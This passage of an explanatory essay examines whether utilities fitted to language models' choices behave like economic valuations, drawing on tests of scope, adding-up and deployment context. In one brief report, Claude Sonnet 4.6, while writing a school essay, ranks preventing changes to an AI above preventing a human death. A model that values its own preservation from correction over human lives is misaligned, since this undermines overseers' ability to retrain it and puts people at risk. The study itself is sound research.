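The same list shows that the number of people saved can matter more than which group they belong to. For Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, the three highest utilities in the comparison of religious groups all belong to outcomes in which 1,000 people are saved, and the three lowest to outcomes in which one person is. A respondent who ignored the number of people saved could not produce that pattern. But a logarithmic curve gives the step from 1 life to 1,000 the same weight as the step from 1,000 to a million, and a model's choices might fit such a curve for at least three reasons.

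The curve may show that the model values each further life less. If so, the second life saved adds 0.69a and the 1,001st adds about 0.001a. Valuing people this way would be disturbing, though it is sensible for goods like coffee mugs, and the model could do it consistently. With equal slopes, going from 100 people saved to 101 would add the same utility in either country, and the Japanese group would get a fixed bonus whatever its size. The model would therefore not value each Japanese life at ten American ones in the usual sense.

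Alternatively, the model may be scope-insensitive, responding to the idea of Americans recovering from a terminal illness and giving the number only slight weight, much as Kahneman thought people respond to the picture of a single oiled bird. In that case, the slope measures how much the number affects the model's answers, and dividing by it produces a rate that has little to do with how the model would trade lives.

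The third possibility is that the curve comes from the measuring scale. Thurstone's method infers utilities from how reliably a respondent picks one option over another. Imagine a respondent to whom every life counts the same, but whose impression of each total is off by a random percentage. It would confuse 1,000 lives with 1,100 about as often as 10 with 11. If s is the typical size of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, then

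P(N over M) = Φ(ln(N/M) / (s√2)).

This is Thurstone's formula with ln N as the utility. An analyst would fit a logarithmic curve to a respondent whose values are linear in N, and the slope would measure the respondent's precision. Psychologists know this pattern as Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference people notice is a fixed proportion of the amount.

If this last explanation is right, the exchange rate can be entirely sound. Suppose the respondent counts each Japanese person as k Americans. The gap between the curves is then a ln k, and dividing by a and taking the exponential gives back k, so the shallow slope doesn't distort the rate. Whether anyone should believe the rate therefore depends largely on which explanation of the curve is right.

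Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, looked for this kind of compression inside models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the two models he studied most closely, the spacing between internal representations of numbers fit a logarithmic pattern much better than a linear one in every layer he tested. But when he asked the models which of two numbers was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight", one needed a difference of about 20 percent to answer reliably, which is within the human range, and the other showed no such threshold. Both performed at chance when comparing durations or distances, although their internal representations of those were also logarithmic.

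A logarithmic representation inside a model is therefore weak evidence about why its choices look logarithmic. It seems unlikely that a large model misreads "1,000" as "1,100" when both are written in digits, so the simplest version of the third explanation is probably wrong for models such as GPT-4o. A model could still read the numbers correctly but judge inconsistently how good the outcomes are.

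Two experiments would help to distinguish between the explanations. One offers the model a choice between saving 100 people for certain and an even chance of saving 10,000 or 1. The average logarithm of the number saved is the same for both options, but the gamble saves about 5,000 people on average. The other asks the model to rate different numbers of lives, first in separate prompts and then side by side.

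| Explanation | 100 lives for certain, or an even chance of 10,000 or 1 | Ratings in separate prompts and side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Each further life matters less | Indifferent | Curved by the same amount in both |
| The number has little influence | The size of the larger number hardly matters | Nearly flat alone, steeper side by side |
| The scale measures reliability | Takes the gamble | Roughly proportional in both |

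### Amounts rated alone and amounts rated together

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, ran both kinds of experiment with small sums of money. They asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). To the ratings of each model they fitted the curve

rating = β × amount^ρ,

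with separate values for gains and losses. The exponent ρ is the same quantity as the scope elasticity that Whitehead used for human surveys, with 0 for no response to the amount and 1 for a proportional one.

Two of the models, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and Moonshot AI's kimi-k2.5, rated the amounts under three conditions. In the first, each prompt contained one amount. In the second, the prompt also included the model's earlier ratings. In the third, the model rated all the amounts in one list.

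| Condition | Exponent for gains, gpt-5-nano | Exponent for gains, kimi-k2.5 | Rating of a win ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each amount alone | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1.4 to 1.6 times as high |
| Earlier ratings in view | 0.34 | 0.56 | 2.2 to 3.6 times as high |
| All amounts in one list | 0.98 | 0.96 | 9.1 to 9.5 times as high |

According to the fitted curves, kimi-k2.5 rated a £1 win at about 18 when it appeared alone and below 5 when it appeared in the list. Across the nine models trained as chatbots, the exponents for amounts rated alone ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. For gpt-4o-mini they were no higher than 0.03, about the same as the shoppers' exponent of 0.02 for birds.

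Separate prompts correspond closely to an external scope test and the list to an internal one, so Kahneman's objection applies to the list. A model can space its ratings evenly because it sees all the numbers together, whatever the sums are worth to it. Marks and Vollberg interpret the change in much this way. They suggest that models reproduce associations learned from text when they see one amount alone, and calibrate ratings against one another when they can compare several. They conclude that the model constructs the value when it answers rather than looking it up.

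Their second task was a choice between a gamble and a sure sum. A respondent for whom £10 really was only one and a half times as good as £1 would turn down an even chance of £10 for a sure £1. Most of the models did not choose like that. Five of the nine, including both models in the table, took the gamble at least 94 percent of the time when it had the higher average pay-off, and at most 10 percent of the time when it had the lower. So for these models and these sums, the curve in the isolated ratings was not a stable diminishing value that also governed their choices. (Some of the others followed the averages much less closely, and gpt-4o-mini barely at all.)

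Eight of the nine models rated a gain more intensely than an equal loss, whereas people making choices usually give losses more weight. Gemini-3-flash put the largest wins at the top of the scale and the largest losses only about halfway to the bottom. The asymmetry also appeared in a base model, which had not yet been trained as a chatbot, so the text models learn from may be partly responsible. It mostly disappeared when the models made choices instead of giving ratings. The models' ratings did not explain their choices reliably better than the sums of money did.

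Marks and Vollberg repeated the exercise with percentage moves in a share price, and the exponents again rose, from between 0.26 and 0.43 when each move was rated alone to 0.98 or 0.99 when the moves were rated in a list. But only two models went through all the conditions, and the list required a different form of answer, which could by itself encourage even spacing. The condition that showed earlier ratings kept the original form, and the curve straightened only partly. Some of the flatness may come from the rating scale, because a model that rates £1 at 45 has little room to rate £12 higher.

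An older, much rougher test gave a similar result in a case where a proportional answer would be reasonable. *Does Chat-GPT display 'Scope Insensitivity'?* describes asking gpt-3.5-turbo what percentage of revenue a company might spend on solving a problem that kept some share of its workforce from working one day a week. Twice as many affected workers means twice as much lost work, so a defender of the model's answers can't appeal to satiation, as with lakes or birds. In separate chats, the model gave the same answer for every share above 25 percent. It also gave almost identical answers when the affected employees could not work at all. When all the questions came in one chat, starting from the smallest share, the answers rose with the size of the problem. The test was informal and the model is long out of date, but Marks and Vollberg found the same difference between separate and shared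 chats in models from 2026.

This affects how much weight to give the finding that fitted utilities rise with number. A typical prompt in the exchange-rate experiments puts two numbers side by side, such as 600 Christians and 500 Muslims, which makes it closer to an internal test than an external one. Researchers could run a stricter test by comparing each number of lives only with outcomes that contain no number, such as a new law or a pet parrot, and fitting the slope from those choices alone. If the slope were much flatter, the side-by-side numbers would have helped create the response that the usual method measures.

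### A water-quality referendum for six models

The fullest test of scope on language models so far is *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026), which uses a contingent valuation survey. Earlier studies of models' willingness to pay tended to compare them with people. For example, *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) calculated willingness to pay from models' choices as travel assistants and used human figures as a descriptive benchmark. Daniel Alexander and Catherine Kling, an economist who works on stated preferences, instead tested whether models' answers change as economic theory predicts, which economists call theoretical validity.

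Alexander and Kling took their text from a published survey by Vossler and colleagues about rivers in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee basins. It describes water quality on six levels, from Level 1 (a natural state) to Level 6 (extreme degradation). Households vote on policies that would improve the water in return for an annual tax for five years. Alexander and Kling left out the published name of the scale to make it less likely that a model would recognise the study.

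The design crosses three improvements with three regions. The improvement raises every area by one level, raises every area to at least Level 3, or raises every area to at least Level 2. The region is the household's own watershed, an equally large watershed elsewhere, or the whole study area, which contains the home and is about 25 times as large. Each of the nine policies was tested at ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 a year and at household incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000. Six models each answered every question ten times, giving 16,200 votes, all but two of them readable.

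The models advised a household of four on how to vote. They could reason freely but had to end with a yes or a no. Alexander and Kling chose this role because it removes inattention as an excuse. A person who offers less money for a policy that delivers strictly more may just be inattentive, but an adviser who recommends doing so has made a mistake.

| Test | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Fewer yes votes at a higher tax | Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra pass; Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o respond clearly only for the distant watershed; Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini mostly fail |
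| Nested scope | A minimum of Level 2 is worth at least as much as a minimum of Level 3 | One violation, within the noise |
| Distance | The distant watershed is worth less than the household's own | Holds in all 33 comparisons |
| Size of region | The whole area is worth at least as much as the local watershed inside it | Sonnet 5 and Terra pass every comparison; Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o fail five of eight |
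| Income | Willingness to pay does not fall as income rises | Holds in all 69 comparisons |

Some models largely failed to respond to price. In the first round, all 600 of Haiku 4.5's answers for a household with an income of $75,000 recommended voting yes, including those at a tax of $3,000 a year. At that tax and income, GPT-4o mini recommended a yes vote in 87 percent of its answers, Terra in 8 percent and Sonnet 5 in none. The differences followed model size and generation rather than developer.

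A model that answers yes at every price has no measurable willingness to pay, so it can hardly fail the other tests. Alexander and Kling did not score comparisons in which the value of both policies was above $3,000, so they treat the remaining tests as uninformative for the oldest models. Most of the useful evidence on scope comes from the other four models, and the strongest comes from Sonnet 5 and Terra.

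Haiku 4.5 can respond to a price in other settings. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had models steer tractors in a simulated harvest and charged them fuel for going around an animal instead of over it. Haiku was one of four models out of six that ran over a larger share of animals as the fuel cost rose. The response was usually less than proportional. For Sonnet 5, the share rose from 17 percent at a cost of 1 unit to 38.7 percent at 8 units. The experiment tests price and not scope, because each decision concerned a single animal. Still, it suggests that Haiku's flat line in the referendum comes at least partly from the way the question is asked.

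A bias towards yes could produce that flat line. Alexander and Kling did not swap the order of the two answers, and they acknowledge that such a bias might explain the models that approve almost every tax. An earlier round also suggests this. In it, they asked the four older models for the highest tax a household with $100,000 should accept. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 a year and GPT-4o mini's from $400 to $1,200. Yet Haiku later approved $3,000 for a poorer household in every vote.

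Desvousges and his colleagues had found the same conflict among the mall shoppers. The models' figures were not stable either. Letting the models reason before answering multiplied Haiku's figures by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

### Passing in direction and passing in size

Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every theoretical test that Alexander and Kling could score, but these tests check only whether value moves in the right direction. The test for the size of the region is especially lenient, since a model passes if it values the larger area at least as much as the smaller one. Economists have argued for years about how much a human respondent's answer should rise, and the same question applies to models. The table uses Alexander and Kling's estimates for a household income of $75,000, with the human averages from the original survey. The last column gives elasticities calculated from their figures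 with Whitehead's formula, taking the larger area as 25 times the smaller.

| Respondent and policy | Own watershed | Whole study area | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, one level better | $1,155 | $1,463 | 0.07 |
| Sonnet 5, at least Level 3 | $1,220 | $1,058 | −0.04 |
| Terra, one level better | $1,623 | $2,066 | 0.07 |
| Terra, at least Level 3 | $1,184 | $1,747 | 0.12 |
| People, one level better | $316 | $300 | −0.02 |
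| People, at least Level 3 | $217 | $207 | −0.01 |

Making the region 25 times as large raises its value to the models by at most about 50%, and doesn't raise its value to people. The negative figures, two for people and one for Sonnet 5, are small enough to be noise. Low elasticities needn't be irrational here, because households care most about the water near them, and the larger region adds only more distant water.

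But distance explains only part of this. Sonnet 5 valued a one-level improvement in a single distant watershed at $462, yet it added only $308 when the improvement was extended from the local watershed to the whole area, which adds about 24 times as much land. Substitution and a limited budget could explain some of this, as they could for the 57 wilderness areas, but so could a habit of offering a customary sum for "cleaner water". The human averages show the same problem more severely, so the newest models handle the size of the region at least as well as the survey's human respondents.

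On water quality, by contrast, people's valuations responded much more to scope, in proportion, than Sonnet 5's did, though both pass the nested test. For their own watershed, people valued the Level 2 minimum at $492, more than twice the $217 they gave for the Level 3 minimum. Sonnet 5 valued the Level 2 minimum about 50 percent more than the Level 3 minimum.

Sonnet 5's estimates also average about four times the human means, and Terra's about six times. Both models respond more strongly to income than people do. Between $35,000 and $75,000, a 1 percent rise in household income raises their estimates by 1.0 to 2.2 percent, while surveys of people usually find well under 1 percent. Alexander and Kling don't assume the human figures are correct, but a household that followed either model's advice would pay much more for clean rivers than similar households say they would.

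They list several other limits. The study covers one survey about one good, and with ten answers per question, a vote share near one half is uncertain by about 15 percentage points. The first round was exploratory, although they recorded their predictions about income and the whole study area before the second round. At $75,000, the votes on the watersheds and on the whole area were collected a week apart. Sonnet 5 and Terra ran under names without a version date, so their figures in the table may come from different versions. Comparisons made on the same day at $35,000 led to the same conclusions about the size of the region.

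A model could also pass every test by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income reduced for distance. A good rule may be enough for a household that wants advice, but *Utility Engineering* makes a claim about what the models themselves value. An adviser can apply a sensible rule about someone else's money without having any values of its own. Sonnet 5's demand curve is good evidence that a recent model can take account of cost and quantity when the question includes a budget and a tax, which the forced choices between lives lack.

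## Crux two: do the values change with what surrounds the question?

Sonnet 5 and Terra valued cleaner water roughly as theory predicts, but Alexander and Kling asked about each policy by itself. Kahneman and Knetsch found that the value people gave a good changed when it was part of a larger package, and a language model that passes every scope test could still show the same effect. A model's choices may also depend on the task it is working on and the person it is working for.

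### Why fitted utilities cannot simply be added

Embedding can't be detected by checking whether a model's fitted utilities for A and for B add up to its utility for both together, because the scale has no natural zero. In this invented example, a model has ranked four outcomes for two polluted lakes, and the last two columns subtract a constant from every utility.

| Outcome | Original utilities | 0.6 subtracted | 1.0 subtracted |
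|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lake is cleaned | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Lake A is cleaned | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Lake B is cleaned | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Both lakes are cleaned | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Sum for Lake A and Lake B | 1.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

All three sets of utilities predict the same choices, but they differ on whether the two lakes are together worth more than the package. The lakes' utilities add up to more than the package's on the original scale, the same amount after subtracting 0.6 from every utility, and less after subtracting 1.0. The constant is subtracted twice from the sum and only once from the package, so an analyst could get any of these results by choosing the constant.

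*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that even when the list of outcomes includes gambles, two expected-utility scales for the same preferences can differ by a constant and a positive multiplier.

The obvious remedy is to set "neither lake is cleaned" at zero. Lake A then has a utility of 0.8, Lake B 0.7 and the pair 1.1. The separate values sum to 1.5, more than the value of the pair, but the adding-up test allows for that because it uses B's value once A is clean. That value is 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3, and 0.8 + 0.3 must equal 1.1. A single set of fitted utilities can never fail the test, because the analyst calculates B's added value by subtraction.

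A real test therefore requires asking the model about B separately, after telling it that A is already clean. It also requires a numeraire, so that this answer is in the same unit as the others.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) claims to have found a zero point that separates a model's good experiences from its bad ones. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, doubts that the underlying evidence distinguishes pleasant states from preferences or role-play. Even if the zero point is sound, it applies to conversations a model has supposedly been through, such as being berated by a user, and not to public goods such as lakes. It also would not solve the problem of subtraction.

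### An adding-up test for a language model

Money is a poor measure of value for a model that has no other use for it, because the model could reasonably approve a clean lake at any price. The prompt must therefore give the money another use. Suppose the model manages a charity's $500,000 fund, and whatever it doesn't spend on lakes will buy mosquito nets. The test then has four steps.

1. **Price A alone.** Neither lake is clean. The model chooses between cleaning Lake A for a stated price and leaving the fund whole. The researcher varies the price, uses a new conversation for each choice, swaps the order of the options, and fits a logit curve. The price at which the choices split evenly is a.
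2. **Price B once A is provided.** In new conversations, the prompt states that Lake A is already clean and that the fund now holds $500,000 minus a. The model chooses whether to clean Lake B as well. The even split gives b.
3. **Price A with B.** The fund is whole again and neither lake is clean. The model chooses whether to buy both together. The even split gives c.
4. **Compare a + b with c**, allowing for the uncertainty in all three.

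Here are two invented models. The even split is α/β, as in the oil-spill survey, with β measured per thousand dollars.

| Question | Model that adds up | Model that shows embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Lake A alone | 2.0/0.05 = $40,000 | 2.0/0.05 = $40,000 |
| Lake B once A is clean | 0.9/0.06 = $15,000 | 1.8/0.05 = $36,000 |
| Both lakes together | 2.2/0.04 = $55,000 | 1.8/0.04 = $45,000 |
| Sum of the separate prices | $55,000 | $76,000 |

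Both models put a higher price on two lakes than on one, so both pass a scope test. But the model on the right prices Lake B at $36,000 on its own, and prices the two lakes together at only $5,000 more than Lake A alone. If each of the three prices has a standard error of $3,000, the $31,000 gap has a standard error of $3,000 × √3, or about $5,200, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

This experiment is easier to control with a language model than with people. In human surveys, respondents who priced B usually got A for free, because nobody could know what each household would have paid for it. With a model, a researcher can measure how much it would pay for A and subtract that amount from the fund. The same model can also answer all three questions without remembering its earlier prices, so it can't adjust them to look consistent.

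A failure would still need checking. The model may have overlooked the sentence about Lake A, so the researcher can ask it which lakes are still polluted. Running the test again with B before A gives another pair of prices that should add up to the same c. If the price hardly affects the choices, α/β is too uncertain for the comparison to be meaningful.

Nobody appears to have published such a test on a language model. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) includes one of the necessary ingredients, a price for a package. In its example, a language model estimates that a simulated bidder called Cecilia values an iPad Air and an Apple Pencil at $612 together. An adding-up test would also need her value for the iPad alone and for the Pencil once she owns the iPad. (It would work even though a Pencil is useless without an iPad, since the theory allows goods to raise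 each other's value.)

The closest result on public goods comes from the water-quality referendum, where some models valued a whole region less than one part of it. For one policy, Alexander and Kling estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued the household's own watershed at $1,620 and the whole region containing it at $919, which would make the value of the rest of the region negative. But they did not ask what the rest of the region was worth once the local watershed was clean, so the values from models that passed their tests might still not add up.

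### Do a model's dollar figures fit together?

In a related test, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) checked whether one set of dollar values could account for a model's answers to different questions about the same goods. Software that shops or books travel for people increasingly relies on such answers, using a language model to turn a user's description of what she wants into numbers.

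Ford and colleagues used two types of question. An item query asks for the most a user would pay for, say, a particular flight. An offer-pair query presents two flights with their fares and asks how much the fare of one would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them. If a single set of values lies behind the answers, it must satisfy

answer for the pair = (value of B − price of B) − (value of A − price of A).

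Suppose a model says that a user would pay up to $350 for flight A, which costs $300, and up to $480 for flight B, which costs $400. A would leave her $50 better off and B $80, so B's fare could rise by $30 before she stopped preferring it. If the model answers the offer-pair query with "B would have to be $20 cheaper", that answer favors A, which contradicts its separate valuations of the two flights.

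The audit also included a test similar to the adding-up test. If swapping flight A for M is worth $20 to the user, and swapping M for B is worth $30, then swapping A for B should be worth $50. Ford and colleagues compared such sums with the model's direct answer for the whole swap. In a true adding-up test, the user would collect more goods at each step, but here the user ends up with one flight. The comparison can therefore detect dollar values that don't add up, but not whether a lake is worth less as part of a package.

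They put 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels to six models, 15 times each. Each prompt contained one question and a short description of the user, such as someone whose main priority was a low fare. For each model, kind of good and description, they found the dollar values that best fitted the answers. They placed no restrictions on these values, so a bad fit could not be due to an assumption about how people value legroom or square feet.

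In the table, the misfit is the typical gap between a model's average answer and the best-fitting values, as a percentage of the average price. The last three columns cover the individual comparisons.

| Model | Misfit: flights | Misfit: apartments | Misfit: hotels | Sums of steps that disagree with the direct answer | Pair answers that disagree with item answers | Preferred offer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
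| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 69% | 85% | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53% | 77% | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 39% | 83% | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 40% | 65% | 2 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55% | 88% | 5 of 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6% | 42% | 1 of 48 |

For every model, Ford and colleagues rejected the claim that the answers fit one set of values throughout. But the percentages in the last columns count statistically detectable disagreements, which can be small. They also make a model look better if its answers vary a lot from one call to the next, because its errors are then harder to detect. That is probably why Qwen has both the fewest detectable disagreements and the worst misfit for hotels.

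For flights and apartments, the misfit is a few percent, which seems tolerable for most purposes, but the misfit for hotels is four to nine times that for flights. This is partly because there were only three hotel rooms, and so only three values to adjust, against 19 flights and 21 apartments. But if the models' inconsistencies were random and the same size everywhere, having fewer values would make the hotel misfit only about 1.3 times that for flights. The hotel offers also included odd ones, such as a half-star room at $1,000 a night, which models may have no settled way of pricing.

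The formula above assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user however much she has already spent. This assumption is least plausible for apartments, which cost up to $3,400 a month, yet apartments have some of the smallest misfits. So it is probably not the main cause of the failures.

Ford and colleagues also split a single change, such as a shorter journey, into more and more small steps. For every model, the sum of 16 steps was further from the direct answer than the sum of two. For GPT-OSS, the average gap grew from 8 percent of the price to 36 percent. A respondent who offers the usual few dollars for any improvement would produce this pattern, which would be the dollar counterpart of embedding. But the test used only four series of steps, and the published figures give only the size of the gaps, not whether the small steps added up to too much or too little.

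The models were estimating somebody else's values from a sentence or two, which was too little to determine most of the dollar amounts. With no memory of its other answers, a model may in effect answer for a slightly different traveller each time. The audit therefore shows less about what a model values than about whether its figures come from a stable source, and these models' figures mostly didn't. Ford and colleagues did not put the questions to people, who might have done no better. They also did not test binary choices, so the forced-choice utilities could still be more consistent than the dollar figures.

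### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

Mazeika and colleagues had shown that GPT-4o's utilities, fitted to forced choices, stayed stable despite typing errors, translation and stretches of unrelated text. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) objected that these changes give a model no reason to answer differently. In ordinary use, a model chooses between options while doing some larger task, which they call the deployment context.

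The study compared a bare question (the neutral context) with four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a script for a vlog (a video diary). A line before the options named the task, and a line after them instructed the model to reason within that task. The model could then write several hundred words before choosing. The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

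To fit the utilities, Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven regions of the world, sums of money won or owed, animals saved, and an AI avoiding shutdown. They tested all 1,225 pairs 20 times in each context, which gave 122,500 choices per model.

The overall ordering hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between two contexts, where 1 means an identical order. Trhlik and colleagues found this unsurprising, since Mazeika and colleagues had reported that different models tend to rank saved lives above money and money above debt. But 61 percent of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts. Within the human-life category, the correlation between Qwen's two most different contexts was only 0.42, although Claude's never fell below 0.96. Claude's least stable category was money, because it treated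 debts more favourably when writing for Reddit. When writing a school essay, Claude also ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing for a vlog and for none in the other contexts.

The fitted utilities have no natural zero, so to compare their sizes, Trhlik and colleagues set the outcome "no change" to zero in every context and divided one utility by another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. When they measured human lives against a large sum of money, the highest ratio was 1.89 times the lowest.

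The figure of 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five contexts. For two contexts taken at random, the typical difference is a factor of 1.55. Some of that difference may come from the choice of "no change" as the zero point. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 2.0 and 1.0, a ratio of 2. If a new context makes "no change" more attractive by 0.4 and changes nothing else, the utilities fall to 1.6 and 0.6 and the ratio rises to 2.7, even though the model's choices between the two outcomes stay the same.

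This ratio also differs from the exchange rate that made *Utility Engineering* famous. Trhlik and colleagues give the number of lives in one region that equal one in another as an example of what shifts, but Mazeika and colleagues calculate that number from the gap between two logarithmic curves and their slope, not by dividing utilities. If the slope is 0.5 and one life has a utility of 2.4 in the first country and 2.0 in the second, about 2.2 lives in the second equal one in the first. If a new context lowers the 2.4 to 2.2, the exchange rate drops to about 1.5, while the ratio of the utilities only drops from 1.2 to 1.1. Exchange rates between lives could therefore be much less stable than the 2.47 suggests, or more stable when "no change" is what moved.

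Trhlik and colleagues made their comparison with paraphrase and temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) in another experiment about countries. They asked models questions such as which of two countries had better vibes, more beautiful people or a higher life expectancy. The table shows how often each kind of change significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices.

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
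|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Paraphrase of the question | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

At the usual threshold, about 5 percent of comparisons would look significant by chance, so temperature had no visible effect and paraphrasing had very little, while context clearly had an effect. But this evidence is about one model's opinions of countries, so we can't tell from it how much of the 2.47 would remain if someone just reworded the questions about lives and money.

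The neutral prompt was not a neutral baseline either. Of the five contexts, only Reddit gave more unusual utilities, and in the country experiment the neutral prompt moved all five models towards favouring richer countries. Most published utilities for language models come from prompts of this kind.

### Prices for a student and for a business traveller

Context more clearly ought to matter when a model chooses for someone else. Reusens and colleagues had three models choose between hotel rooms in Hong Kong for a user who left every decision to them. The rooms differed in seven respects, including the view, the floor and access to a club with breakfast and evening cocktails, and cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. From 240 choices, the researchers calculated what each model would pay for each feature on the user's behalf. The table gives the figures for club access in Hong Kong dollars,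 next to estimates from a survey of human guests.

| What the model knew about the user | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 (all) |
| Student on a tight budget | −190 | 160 | No estimate | 411 (leisure) |
| Business traveller whose company pays | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 | 513 (business) |

Gemini has no estimate for the student because it always took the cheaper room, so no other feature had any effect. Its figure for the business traveller is nearly 30 times the price of the most expensive room. If the company pays for everything, the price should hardly matter, so a sensible assistant would produce a huge figure, though that figure has no useful meaning as a price.

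A user's history had a similar effect. Three past choices of the more expensive room multiplied the value of club access by 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. Three choices of the cheaper room generally lowered the models' values. A single, clear example of a cheaper choice lowered every value for Llama and Gemini but raised most of them for GPT-4o, and that increase is hard to defend as a reading of the user's wishes.

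Reusens and colleagues also changed the descriptions. Cutting the mention of breakfast and cocktails roughly halved the value of the club. Adding beautiful boats and sunsets to the harbour view doubled its value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could exploit this, and they may well be right. But these changes altered the good as well as the wording, since losing breakfast makes the club worse and adding a sunset improves the view.

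Swapping the two rooms is a cleaner test because it gives the model no new information. After the swap, Llama's value for a harbour view fell from HK$511 to HK$193, and GPT-4o's rose from HK$116 to HK$365. Gemini's fell only from HK$264 to HK$241. For two of the three models, this irrelevant change moved the value by more than the factor of 2.47 that Trhlik and colleagues found between writing tasks.

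Who is asking can also affect a model's choice, even when the choice isn't on that person's behalf. Trhlik and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report Anthropic published with the model in April 2026. Anthropic found that the model's choices between pairs of options changed substantially with who asked and how. The test concerned a narrow question about the model's welfare, but it is evidence from the developer itself that the model's stated preferences are not fixed.

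### Should context matter?

Mazeika answered the rewording that named the people left to die by saying that different text describes a different state of the world. The same reply could be made to every result here. A model that books the same room for a student and an executive is a bad assistant, and an economist would not call a household inconsistent because its answers changed when its income did.

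The reply largely succeeds for travellers, though it can't explain the swapped rooms or GPT-4o's odd response to a frugal guest. Writing tasks are harder to judge. Someone who picks a heart-warming rescue for a vlog and a politically important one for a news article is choosing what suits each audience, without changing her mind about whose life matters. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects.

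But this defence of the model's values undermines the measurement of them. If the model's choices in a vlog reflect what suits a vlog, its answers to a bare questionnaire may also reflect what suits that format. The fitted utilities would then not show what the model values apart from any task.

Some of the shifts also concern facts. The country experiment asked which country is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy, and both questions have fairly objective answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices on life expectancy differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of contexts, although the correct answer doesn't depend on context. These shifts were small, however. The average gap in rank between richer and poorer countries moved by 0.4 of a place on the factual questions and by 1.9 on matters of taste. Facts constrain answers in a way that tastes cannot, so the smaller shift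 on factual questions doesn't prove that the extra movement on matters of taste was a sensible adjustment to the audience.

Changing the language of a prompt provides a similar check. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) reports how much money models would accept on a user's behalf for an inconvenience such as waiting. Switching from English to another language nearly always raised the sum, in some cases a hundredfold. Cost of living, which a model might reasonably infer from the language, doesn't explain why French, Dutch and Chinese prompts often produced much higher sums than English ones. GPT-4o's utilities were highly correlated across languages, but a correlation over many outcomes can be high even when particular prices change a lot.

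The reply also risks being untestable. Someone who may give a model different values in every context can fit any set of answers, just as a defender of contingent valuation who may invoke substitutes or disbelief after the fact can explain any flat scope test. To make the reply testable, its proponents have to say beforehand which contexts should move a value and in what direction. Reusens and colleagues could do this for cheap and expensive histories, but it is much less clear whether a debt should look better in a Reddit post than in a school essay.

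An adding-up test checks a more exact prediction. It measures the value of Lake B after cleaning Lake A and shrinking the fund. B's value can fall by any amount, as long as the values of the parts still add up to the value of the whole. A researcher could run the test separately in each deployment context. If a model's prices differed between a news article and a vlog but added up within each, the model would be making real trade-offs that depend on the task. If the prices didn't add up in any context, the differences between contexts would hardly matter, because none of the prices would reliably show what the model would give up.

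## Crux three: do stated values predict what the respondent does?

People who tell an interviewer they would pay $50 to protect a wilderness may not pay when asked for the money. Scope and adding-up tests can't detect this, because a respondent who doubles every figure still passes both. A survey has criterion validity when its answers match real behaviour. No such behaviour existed for the passive-use losses from the *Exxon Valdez* spill, so economists tested the method on goods they could actually sell or provide.

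### What people say and what they pay

In a typical experiment, one group says what it would pay for something and another group faces the same offer with real money. The gap between the two amounts is called hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covers 83 comparisons from 28 studies that used the same method for both groups. The median ratio of hypothetical to real value was 1.35, but the mean was about 2.6 because people greatly overstated what they would pay in a few comparisons. The bias was smaller when people chose between options, and there was weak evidence that it was larger for public goods.

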